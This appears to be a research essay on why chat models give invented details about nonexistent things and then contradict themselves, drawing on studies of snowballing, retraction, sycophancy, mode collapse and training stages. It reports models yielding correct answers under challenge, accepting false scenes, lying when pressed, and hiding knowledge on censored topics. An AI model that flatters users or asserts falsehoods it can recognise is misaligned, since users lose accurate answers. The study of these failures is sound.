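These judgments are also easy to disturb. After Nutter and colleagues trained the chat model on invented documents about other subjects, the probability that Harry Potter was real rose to 55%. When they instead trained the base model on the same documents and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model, the probability rose to only 25%.

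### Where a denial would have to act

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have traced how a nonexistence statement affects any of these features. Where it acts is therefore still a hypothesis, but word order limits the possibilities. In models of this kind, the internal state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. In "When was Methods in Intelligent Human first held? No conference of this name exists.", the denial comes too late to change how familiar the name seemed when the model processed it. It can affect only later states, including those that produce the reply. If the denial comes first, it can also affect how the model processes the name in the question.

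The denial would act most directly by activating the "can't answer" features. These are already active when Haiku corrects a premise, so the name wouldn't have to seem any less familiar. But the denial would have to outweigh any suppression caused by a familiar-looking name. If it only partly did so, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes give a date. Similarly, in Rana's experiment, banning a word often made it less likely to appear without preventing it.

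The model may also correctly classify the conference as unreal because of the denial, but treat it as fiction. It might still describe the conference, because being fictional is not a reason to decline a question. "Which school did Harry Potter attend?", for example, has a correct answer.

In a similar example from Itai and colleagues, Qwen was asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth and at first replied that Pineworth was not a real nation. After the researchers subtracted the ambiguity direction, Qwen described Pineworth in its reasoning as a fictional country from a series of fantasy novels, then credited the anthem to the novelist in its final answer. This is a single example from an altered model, and the prompt did not say that Pineworth doesn't exist, but it shows that a model can label something fictional and still answer a question about it as fact.

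An experiment could test these possibilities by comparing prompts with and without a denial that the thing exists, and measuring both the features and the replies. An equally long statement that the thing exists would serve as a control. If the denial barely activated the "can't answer" features, the problem would be that the statement doesn't reach the mechanism for declining. If it activated them strongly and the model still gave a date, the problem would have to have another cause.

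## Why the model contradicts itself after answering

A denial that only weakly affects the mechanism for declining could explain why a model gives a date for Methods in Intelligent Human after the user has said that no such conference exists. It doesn't explain why the model then states that the conference is invented. The later statement could mean that the model already knew this when it gave the date, but that depends largely on what happened between the two statements.

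### Within a reply, between conversations and after a challenge

A model sometimes contradicts itself within a single reply, as in "It was first held in Vienna in 2011. However, no conference of this name exists." The user said nothing between the two sentences, so pressure from the user can't explain the change. But the first sentence was already in the model's input when it wrote the second, so its internal state had changed. The denial is therefore only weak evidence about the state that produced the date.

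A model can also give a date for the conference in one conversation and, in another, deny that the conference exists, much as GPT-OSS 20B did with the invented names in PhantomBench. The denial shows how the model responds to a different question, but not what it represented when it gave the date.

A denial is hardest to interpret when it follows a challenge such as "Are you sure?", because the challenge may have caused it. In one exchange posted online, a user asked Claude 4 for the seahorse emoji. The model produced a unicorn and an octopus, then correctly wrote that there probably wasn't a seahorse emoji. When the user asked whether it was sure, Claude replied that the user was right to question this and that there actually was one, then printed a wave and a seal.

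Here the model gave up a correct answer. If its first answer had been wrong, the same tendency to yield would have looked like error correction. To distinguish yielding from error correction, an experimenter has to challenge correct answers as well as incorrect ones.

### Committed by the opening words

After "Methods in Intelligent Human was first held in", a place or a year is by far the most likely continuation. Much of the outcome therefore depends on the first few words, and the probability of the whole failure can be split into three parts:

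P(failure) = P(opening) × P(detail | opening) × P(denial | opening and detail)

"The opening" means any start to the answer that treats the conference as real. Stating in the prompt that the conference does not exist should make this opening rarer, but it should also make a later denial more likely, because the model can repeat the denial from the prompt. The numbers below are invented to show how these effects could combine.

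| | Opening | Detail | Denial | Replies with invented details | Replies that also deny it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 88% | 2% |
| Question and nonexistence statement | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 20% | 10% |

In this example, the statement prevents more than three quarters of the invented details but makes self-contradiction about five times as common. A rise in contradictions could therefore mean that the statement is partly working.

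The best-known evidence that early words can commit a model to later errors concerns models that are now obsolete. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was)
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had)
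- whether a series of flights connects two cities, given a list of 12 flights (it never did)

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right in 39.9% of cases and GPT-4 in only 16.6%. After giving a wrong answer, they always tried to justify it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. When the researchers asked GPT-4 in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it correctly said no. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims this way, and ChatGPT recognised 67%.

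Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. A model can do only limited computation before it writes each token, too little to settle questions like these, so its first word is often a bad guess. The guess stays in the input, and the model writes a justification to fit it. Asking the model to "think step by step" cut the errors sharply and eliminated them on the senator questions. But in about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, it made a claim that it would reject if asked about it separately.

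The recognition rates may overstate what the models know. In the prime number set, every proposed factor was false, so a model that tended to say "no" would have scored well. Recognising a false factor is also much easier than testing whether a number is prime, so a model could recognise some false factors without knowing whether the number is prime.

Only part of this account applies to the invented conference. The opening of the answer can commit the model in the same way, but the question doesn't require a long calculation, because the prompt already contains the correct reply. Snowballing also predicts the wrong ending. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes it as a strengthened association with the false answer, just as mentioning *The Lion King* strengthens the association with Elton John. "Vienna in 2011" should therefore make a sentence about the organisers more likely, not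 a denial that the conference exists.

Commitment can therefore explain the invented date and any details that follow it, but not the reversal. The reversal may be caused by the user's statement that the event does not exist, which remains in the input throughout. While the model is completing "was first held in", a denial would hardly fit the grammar, but it becomes possible again once the sentence ends. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why the denial tends to come in the next sentence.

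### When a model takes an answer back

Models do not correct most of their wrong answers. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied retraction, defined as a model's immediate, unprompted acknowledgment that its answer was wrong. They asked three instruction-tuned models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and "Name a child of Joe Jackson". They let each model continue from one of its earlier answers, such as "Hillary Clinton", to see whether it would retract the answer.

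They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. So in principle, the models had the information to correct every one of these answers. The table gives the percentage they retracted.

| Model | Birthplace and profession | Children of celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

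The models rarely retracted an answer, but when they did, the answer was usually wrong (in 77% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the questions).

Yang and Jia tested whether the models' internal states marked the answers as false without this affecting the text, or marked them as true. They trained probes on correct and incorrect answers to unrelated trivia and science questions, then applied them to the models' states just after each answer. The probes were poor at predicting whether an answer was correct, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. When a model did not retract a wrong answer, its state usually resembled the state after a correct answer.

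This is the most direct evidence against the idea that the model "knew all along" that its answer was wrong. Although the model could give Clinton's birthplace correctly in another conversation, it seems to have represented "Hillary Clinton" as a correct answer just after writing it. However, the probes measure the model's state after the answer, so the model could have represented the answer differently while producing it.

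The researchers also used steering to test whether this state affects retraction. They calculated the direction from the average state after incorrect answers to the average state after correct ones, then added or subtracted it at the last token of the answer. Subtracting it made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, and adding it reduced retraction almost to zero. Half or nearly half of the answers Llama retracted were correct, so the direction controls whether a model retracts but doesn't make it better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

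Whether the model contradicts itself depends partly on whether it keeps writing. Llama 3.1 8B ended its sentence or its whole reply right after the answer in 74% of the birthplace cases, which left little room for a correction. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue, it retracted 57.4% of its wrong answers instead of 25.8%. The same change made no difference on the questions about celebrities' children. A model that answers "2011" and stops can't contradict itself, so an experiment that asks for short answers could miss this part of the failure.

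Training can also change how often a model retracts its answers. After fine-tuning on examples that ended in "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", Llama retracted 84.5% of its wrong answers about birthplaces, though the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. The probes also tracked correctness better, which suggests that the training improved the model's internal assessment and didn't just teach it a phrase.

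Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because they often retract their answers, with remarks such as "Wait, no, that's not right". A reversal in a reasoning model's working is harmless if the final reply is consistent. The questions in Yang and Jia's two main tests are about real people, and none includes a statement that something doesn't exist. When asked for the date of an invented conference, a model has no separate knowledge of the date to check its answer against, so only the prompt or the unfamiliar name could lead it to correct itself.

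### The seahorse emoji

In 2025 the seahorse emoji became a famous example of a chatbot contradicting itself in a single reply. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes how GPT-5, asked whether the emoji exists, produced a long series of wrong emoji and reversals before it reached the correct answer. The user's question didn't say that the emoji doesn't exist. It also didn't presuppose that the emoji exists, although a request to print it would.

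In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, AI researcher Theia Vogel suggests two reasons why models treat the emoji as real. Many people wrongly remember having seen it, and their recollections are in the training data. Models and people might also both infer that it exists because Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, includes so many other sea animals. According to the passage quoted in duncan.dev's piece of the same title, somebody formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

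Vogel then used the logit lens, a method introduced for GPT-2 in the post *interpreting GPT*, to follow what happens before the model prints the emoji. According to Spicker's explanation of the result in *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026), the late layers build a representation that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". This is a sensible way to produce an emoji that exists. Combining "horse" with "emoji", for example, would lead to the horse emoji.

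The difficulty comes at the last step, where the model turns its internal state into a choice of token. It compares the state h with a stored vector u(t) for each token t in its vocabulary:

score(t) = h · u(t)

Tokens with higher scores are more probable. There is no vector for a seahorse emoji, but some token always has the highest score. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes an explanation by Brian Huang in which the highest-scoring token is a fish. Other models print a horse, a dolphin or a shell.

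The wrong emoji then becomes part of the input. After "Here is the seahorse emoji" and a fish, the obvious continuation is a correction, so the model writes one. But it corrects only the choice of emoji. The claim that a seahorse emoji exists is still in the text, and the model tries again and produces another wrong emoji. Spicker says this can continue until the model settles into a cycle or gives up.

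On this account, the model treated the emoji as real when it first answered and was not concealing any knowledge that the emoji is missing. It could not detect the substitution before it printed the token. Its correction is based on new information, the fish emoji in its own output.

Spicker goes further and argues that this isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense, because the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its output vocabulary falls short. On this view, more factual training wouldn't help. That seems wrong, because "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji" is a false statement about Unicode, and the model makes it before it has to choose any emoji. A model that had learned that the emoji doesn't exist probably wouldn't try to print it.

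Results from other models support this objection. When heise put the question to Gemini and Meta AI, both answered that the emoji doesn't exist and mentioned the online discussions about it. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, five later models, including GPT-5.4, all answered no. At least one, Sonar Pro, quoted the reference site Emojipedia, so it may have looked the answer up. These five models only had to answer yes or no, though, and a request to print the emoji might be a harder test.

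A user's anecdote about ChatGPT comes closer to the failure. The user asked why language models think that a seahorse emoji exists, which strongly implies that it doesn't. ChatGPT gave a sensible explanation, then added as a "fun fact" that Unicode does have one, and went into the usual loop. It made the error even though its own reply had already explained it correctly. But this is one report of one conversation, and the user only implied that the emoji doesn't exist. The model's training also gave it some reason to treat the emoji as real, which it doesn't have for an invented conference.

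The correction mechanism doesn't apply here either. A fish in place of a seahorse is visibly wrong, but "Vienna in 2011" is a normal way to complete a sentence about a conference, so nothing in the date itself would prompt the model to correct it.

The emoji also shows why a nonexistence statement should be precise. *Long time no sea* (2026), a blog post on the history of emoji, reports that a 1988 Toshiba word processor had a seahorse among its built-in symbols. So "there has never been a seahorse emoji" is apparently false, even though "there is no seahorse emoji in Unicode" is still true.

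### Scenes that no film contains

A model can also contradict itself in the opposite order, first labeling something as false and later describing it as real. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) starts from a conversation about *Good Will Hunting*. The user asked a GPT model for its favourite character and scene, then asked, "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" The film has no such scene, but the model described one.

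When the conversation was repeated with 1,000 popular films, 12 models confirmed a Hitler reference in 40.9% of the films on average, and in 53.3% once the user had insisted there was an explicit one. GPT-5's rate rose from 46.1% to 67.9%. Some of these confirmations were correct, because about 11.6% of the films do mention Hitler. Claude Sonnet 4 confirmed a reference in only 5.2% of films at first, less than half the true share, so it presumably denied some real references.

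For the main experiment, Dutta and colleagues had five models write two true and two false statements about each film. Each model then judged its statements, without the labels, as true, false or unknown. Finally, a user described the model's two false statements as favourite scenes from the film. The table gives the percentage of judgments that matched the model's own labels, excluding "unknown" judgments, and the percentage of cases in which the model went along with the false scenes.

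| Model | Judged its own statements correctly | Accepted its own false scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | very few |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% |

Gemini and Grok did almost equally well at judging the statements, but Gemini accepted false scenes about five times as often as Grok. DeepSeek described an escape attempt that doesn't happen in *The Shawshank Redemption* as "gut-wrenching". Results for 1,000 novels were similar. Evidently, a model that can recognise a false statement won't necessarily object when a user treats it as true.

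The researchers did not check every statement against the films, and they acknowledge that when a model labels a scene false and later accepts it, the label may have been the mistake. This probably explains few cases, since most models agreed well with one another, but it means the rates aren't exact.

GPT-5 confirmed a vague Hitler reference in nearly half the films, but accepted only 13.3% of its own false scenes. A false scene often contradicts the plot, for example by showing the recapture of a character who escapes, while a passing reference to Hitler contradicts almost nothing. The two tests also differ in wording, so the comparison is loose. Still, an invented conference is more like the passing reference, because the model has learned no facts that rule out Vienna or 2011.

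The conversation also encourages the model to pretend. A chat model hasn't watched any films, so it can name a favourite scene only by answering as a person would. Chat models make other claims of this kind, such as having spent a weekend on research. A model already talking as a film fan may stay in that role when the user mentions a scene. The user in these tests asserts that the scene exists, so the results measure agreement with a false claim. A user who denies that a conference exists and then asks about it encourages the model both to say that the conference doesn't exist and to answer as if it does.

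### "It knew all along"

A later denial shows that the model knew the truth when it first answered only if the relevant information was active then and something kept it out of the reply. This can happen. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that most leading models scored well on tests of truthfulness but had a substantial tendency to lie when pressed to. But a denial could also have at least three other explanations.

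The later question may have prompted the model to use information that the earlier one did not. Asking whether 13 is a factor of 9677 prompts a simple division that the model never performed when it answered "No". The model may also have changed its answer because the user challenged it, as Claude 4 did when a user doubted its correct statement about the emoji. Or it may have been playing along with a fiction when it first answered, in which case that answer was not a sincere claim.

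An informal test on Gemini in 2026 is a hard case, because the model did have the correct information and later labeled its own answer as pretence. The tester gave Gemini three prompts with false premises, written in academic language. One asked for an explanation by "Phlogiston Theory" of why a candle goes out in a jar, without mentioning oxygen. Another cited an invented observatory to claim that heavier objects fall faster in a vacuum. The last cited an invented "Institute for Advanced Topology", which had supposedly proved that a circle can have four right-angled corners, and asked for the area of such a circle with a radius of 5.

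Gemini complied each time without caveat. It gave the circle's area as 100, the area of a square with sides of 10, and made up terms such as "Quat-Radial Manifold". The tester then asked three more questions in the same session. Gemini correctly answered that a circle can't have such corners and that the institute's result doesn't exist. It picked "compliance with a counterfactual framework" from three descriptions of its earlier text. The tester concluded that the correct facts had been available to Gemini throughout and that it had used them to work out what to avoid saying.

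The best explanation of the first answers is that Gemini was playing along. The prompts told it to leave out oxygen and not to "revert to traditional Euclidean geometry", which is close to telling it to write within a made-up system. The phlogiston request also had a historical basis. Eighteenth-century chemists explained the candle by saying that the air in the jar became saturated with phlogiston, and they used the term "phlogisticated air", which the tester thought Gemini had invented. Even so, the prompt described the theory as proven, and a good reply would have said that it was abandoned long ago.

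Gemini's answers to the follow-up questions are weak evidence about what it represented earlier. The first question mentioned "standard Euclidean geometry", which supplied the framework that the original prompt had excluded. The last included a description of the earlier text as compliance with something Gemini had been "asked to sustain". A model could choose that description because it fits the visible conversation, without any access to its earlier internal states. The published follow-up questions also cover only the circle, so they don't show what happened with phlogiston or gravity.

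The tester's argument has some force, because an instruction not to use Euclidean geometry can only work if the model represents Euclidean geometry in some way. But a model can represent a subject without representing its current answer as false. The tester acknowledges that Gemini may have switched quickly between frameworks instead of holding both at once, and proposes checking whether features for the correct geometry were active while Gemini wrote the false answer. That would give much better evidence than asking the model afterwards.

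The evidence for hidden knowledge is stronger in two Qwen3 models that give false answers on censored topics. Researchers got more honest answers from these models by removing the chat format and letting them continue a text. When asked to classify their own replies as true or false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Both methods drew on facts that were in the models' weights.

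No such test is possible for the founding date of an invented conference, because the weights contain no true date to recover. The only relevant fact the model could have had is that the conference doesn't exist, and here the user has just said so. When the model then writes "no conference of this name exists", it may only be repeating the user's sentence, which it could do even if that sentence had not affected the choice of "Vienna".

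## Which stage of training produces the return to a stock answer

A chat model may return to a stock answer even after a prompt has steered it away or somebody has edited its reply halfway through. Users tend to describe this as the model being "pulled back". The phrase describes only a pattern in the text, in which many different beginnings lead to much the same ending.

A failing reply about Methods in Intelligent Human may return to a stock answer twice. It begins the way answers to "When was it first held?" usually begin, then switches to a denial, which is also a stock response to questions about unfamiliar names. If training produced either habit, comparing versions of the same model from different training stages should show when it appeared.

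### "Are bugs real?"

The standard example comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) by the pseudonymous researcher janus, who asked text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, "Are bugs real?" Nearly every reply stated that there was no one answer and ended by leaving it to the individual. The model gave most of the tokens in its replies very high probabilities, often above 99%. Replies from davinci, a base model, varied much more.

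janus then changed the answer partway through and let the model continue from the change. Replacing "since there" with "since bugs" altered the middle of the reply but hardly altered the ending. In another test, janus inserted a remark that some people "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model worked around it and finished with exactly the same sentence as before. Only after several more edits did one reply avoid that ending and conclude that bugs are probably real.

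janus calls a drastic bias towards particular replies mode collapse, a mode being one of the most probable outcomes. An attractor is a stock response to which the text returns after something has pushed it off course. The edits are the evidence for an attractor, since a model could give the same reply every time and still go somewhere new after a small change. janus found no such attractors in the base model.

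An obvious suggestion is to make the choice of tokens more random. Software does this by raising a setting called temperature, T, which changes each token's probability p(i) to

p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities. janus found that T = 1.4 made little difference to the answer about bugs. At 1.9 the replies soon broke down into nonsense, but until then they stayed close to the usual answer.

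Raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more probable, whether or not it would begin a reasonable alternative answer. Suppose one token has a probability of 99.9% and 10,000 others share the rest equally. At a temperature of 1.4, the first token still has 91%. At 1.9 it has 33%, but the other 67% is spread over thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at that point.

None of these prompts contradicted the model's usual answer, so they don't show an attractor overriding a user's statement. But janus reported that questions and instructions were especially likely to produce collapse, presumably because they resembled the training examples, so prompts of that kind may be a good place to look for such an override.

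### The correction about RLHF

janus at first blamed RLHF, and the post's original title was *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*. But OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. It had used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score, 7 out of 7. janus put a correction at the top of the post and let the observations stand. Dozens of people had discussed the behaviour with janus over several months, and none had pointed out the mistake.

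The correction doesn't completely rule out RLHF as a cause. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, explained that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those models, but if some had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning on their outputs could have reproduced their tendencies.

Reinforcement learning can apparently produce an attractor of its own. Paul Christiano told janus about a GPT model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt was. In at least one case, the model broke off a story, inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. This is an anecdote about an extreme case, and the model was rewarded for positive sentiment rather than for what human raters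 preferred.

The following year, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) tried some of janus's prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 had strongly favoured 97, but text-davinci-003 did not. The post compared the models by entropy:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the trained ones.

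Another of janus's examples held up less well in the later test. In stories about a lawyer hired by an AI system, text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave. Davinci, which had no instruction training, did the same in six of ten continuations. The low temperature of 0.3 would have favoured common endings, but it's hard to attribute this ending to fine-tuning when the base model also favours it.

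The post suggests that RLHF might cause less collapse than fine-tuning because RLHF usually includes a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. However, the reference in OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe was the fine-tuned model, so the penalty would also have helped preserve any stock answer the model had learned in fine-tuning.

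### Poems that rhyme anyway

The essayist Gwern was not persuaded by the post, and replied that text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT kept writing rhyming poetry against explicit instructions, while stating that the poems did not rhyme. The older text-davinci-002 readily varied its poems. It seemed to Gwern that the base model's output varied most and the RLHF model's least.

The poems resemble the failure more closely than the answer about bugs does, because the prompt ruled out the usual response and the model's statement conflicted with what it had just written. But the model's statement about the poem was false, whereas in a reply that gives a date and then denies that the conference exists, the later statement is true. The poem prompt also gave an instruction about style, which doesn't concern whether something exists.

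Gwern thought the entropy test measured the wrong thing. A hundred stories can differ in almost every word and still all end at a wedding, so the next token may be hard to predict even when the outcome is easy to predict. Gwern suggested comparing whole replies by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The post's author had already tried this, but the embeddings put similar replies far apart.

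### Variety at each stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) makes roughly the comparison Gwern had wanted. It covers 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released it at every stage of training, and measures the average distance in meaning between 16 replies to each prompt.

One stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

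| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning removed more variety than any other training stage in both Think and Instruct, which fits the corrected account of text-davinci-002. But the training data seem to matter as much as the stage. Think was fine-tuned on the written reasoning of only two other models, while Instruct was fine-tuned on a broader mix. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned version of Think and restored some of the variety that Think had lost.

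Gwern was also right about the measurement. Think's stories varied more in wording than the base model's but were more alike in meaning. The score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

These results are weaker evidence about RLHF, because the reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards. They are evidence against the idea that a KL penalty is what preserves variety, since Think's reinforcement learning had no such penalty and variety rose slightly.

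Low variety isn't a fault in itself. A model that always answered "There is no such conference" would have very little variety and be right every time. A stage of training can explain the failure only if it favours the wrong stock answer or makes the model less responsive to a prompt that rules that answer out.

### Invented answers before and after tuning

Base models make things up even without post-training. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, gave Pythia base models openings such as "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", followed by the start of a numbered list. There is no known manga artist of that name. None of the models declined, and the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion weights to over 30% in larger ones. The opening introduced a list of 25 manga, so the natural continuation was a list of titles.

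In their comparison of base and tuned models, they asked about real subjects but requested more answers than existed. The tuned models generally repeated themselves less and invented more than the base models. Nearly all the tuned models invented even more when told to list only facts they were sure of.

In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave models documents and a question, and told them to answer "NO-RES" if the documents did not contain the answer. When given a single document without the answer, the tuned version of Llama 2 7B followed this instruction 30.23% of the time. The base version seldom did, although it answered more questions correctly overall. So tuning made these models, which are now badly out of date, more likely both to invent answers and to obey an instruction to decline.

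*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the stages by testing successive versions of Tülu 3 on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises. On most kinds of question, the model declined more often after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. The main exception was questions with missing context, which it declined far less often after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then made the model worse at declining.

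The test counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses doubt or points out a problem with the question, even if it also gives a partial answer. A reply that gave a date for an invented conference and then denied that the conference existed might therefore count as a success, and scores could improve even if such replies became more common.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, also tested Tülu 3, but on 22,267 questions that do have answers. They called an answer confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95, using the geometric mean:

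(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Confident errors rose at every stage, from 63 in the base model to 852 in the final model. Confident correct answers also became more common, so the fairer comparison is the last column, which is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Confident and wrong | Confident and right | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28% | 6.49% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.16% | 13.25% | 8% |
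| DPO | 2.79% | 21.29% | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 3.83% | 24.62% | 13% |

The thirteenfold rise in confident errors is thus partly due to an increase in confident answers overall, but those answers also became about three times as likely to be wrong. The paper gives inconsistent counts of confident errors for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, 38 in one place and 63 in another, but the difference is too small to affect the trend.

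After fine-tuning and DPO, the same model became better at declining but also made more confident mistakes. This is probably because Huang and colleagues told the models to reply with only a name, which left them little room to express doubt. Verifiable rewards worsened the results in both studies.

Huang and colleagues also gave tuned models a bare question without the chat format. The base Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors, while the tuned version made 637 with the chat format and 108 without it. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase after tuning to changed weights, but for this model the format accounts for most of it. In Mistral 7B, about half of the increase remained without the format. A fair comparison of training stages therefore requires testing every version both with and without the chat format.

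The paper describes its confident errors as attractors because 68.4% of them came back unchanged when the models answered again with random sampling. That isn't very surprising, since Huang and colleagues had picked answers that the models gave very high probabilities. They didn't edit the replies partway through, so it isn't known whether the models would then have returned to the same errors.

### Training that weakens the prompt

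A model can have a strong default and still drop it when instructed to. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training also damages the ability to drop a default. They trained three models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group, and then told them to answer from the opposite side.

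The theory behind such training shows how a small preference can turn into a fixed habit. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the odds between two replies, A and B, as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

A larger β means a weaker penalty. If replies A and B start out equally likely and the reward for A is only 0.1 higher, a β of 30 makes the model give A about 95% of the time.

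As training went on, the models gave the trained answer more often by default and became harder to steer away from it. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF, so the effect was not specific to one method. When steering failed on multiple-choice questions, the models chose the trained answer whichever side the prompt told them to take. In most of these cases, they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested side. Training them only to identify the matching answer restored much of the lost ability without changing their default much.

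This is the closest test of a learned default overriding the prompt, but it concerns values, not facts. If nearly all of a model's training questions have answers, the model might likewise become worse at acting on a statement that there is nothing to describe. However, the experiment's training was deliberately one-sided, while real training data often include corrections of false premises. Laubrock also found that tuned models handled "not" better than their base versions, so a loss of understanding seems less likely here.

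Related habits don't all appear at the same stage. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked how a user's stated opinion changes a model's answers. In eight of the 13 models, the pattern first got more than halfway to its final form at supervised fine-tuning, and in the other five it did so at a later stage. But deference to users, like politeness, should make a model accept a user's statement that something doesn't exist.

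*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that Olmo 3 could already barely distinguish fabricated statistics from sound ones after supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages helped little. The paper reports no results from before fine-tuning, so the weakness could have existed earlier.

Post-training could also entrench invented answers because the model learns partly from text it generates. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models' scores on their own hallucinations generally rose after the models had produced those hallucinations in training. But for one group of questions, the score rose from about 65 to 78 before the model had produced the corresponding hallucinations, so some of the increase must have another cause.

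### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these comparisons gave a model a nonexistence statement. An experiment that did so could use four versions of one open model, such as Tülu 3: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each version would answer the same questions about invented names under three conditions:

- the question alone
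- the question followed by a statement that the thing has never existed
- the question and the statement, with an instruction to begin the reply by repeating the statement

Like janus's edits, the repetition puts the denial into the model's own reply, and the rest of the reply shows whether the text goes back to describing the conference. An instruction to repeat an unrelated sentence of the same length would be a control. With 300 names and 20 replies to each prompt, the three main conditions would produce 72,000 replies, which is manageable for a model of this size.

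The explanations make different predictions about how often replies would contain invented details.

| Explanation | Across the stages | With the statement | With the statement repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question's presupposition | Present in the base model | Details become rare | Details stay rare |
| Weak effect of negation | Worst in the base model | Details fall least where they were most likely | Details fall further |
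| False recognition of names | The same familiar-looking names fail after each tuning stage | Those names still draw details | Those names still draw details |
| Commitment to the opening words | Similar at every stage | Details come first, then a denial | Details almost disappear |
| A default learned in fine-tuning | Sharp rise after fine-tuning | The statement loses much of its effect | Details return after the denial |
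| Reward for answering | Sharp rise after DPO or reinforcement learning | The statement loses much of its effect | Details return after the denial |

More than one explanation could be right, so the results might reflect a mixture. Invented details could also become more common because fine-tuning made the model readier to answer, without making it ignore the user. Suppose they doubled from 40% to 80% of replies to the question alone, and from 10% to 20% when the prompt also stated that the thing does not exist. The statement would still prevent three quarters of them, as it did before fine-tuning. If the rate with the statement rose from 10% to 60% instead, the statement would prevent only a quarter of them and would have lost most of its effect.

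Base models need help to answer questions at all, so the experimenter could show every version the same short transcript of ordinary questions and answers, then test the tuned versions again in their chat format. The transcript should contain no nonsense questions, because GPT-3's "yo be real" replies showed how readily a model copies its examples.

Nutter and colleagues have already published suitable names for 47 made-up things, including people, after searching the web for each one. They left out five candidates that a model could not classify correctly, four of them made up. Made-up names like those four would be worth keeping in an experiment, since they are the most likely to expose false recognition.

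It would also help to know whether the model understood the statement that the thing does not exist. A separate run could keep that statement in the prompt and ask the real-or-fictional question from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, which would show whether the statement had changed the model's answer to that question. If the model answered "fictional" but still supplied a date when asked for one, it would be unlikely that it supplied the date because it had failed to understand the statement.

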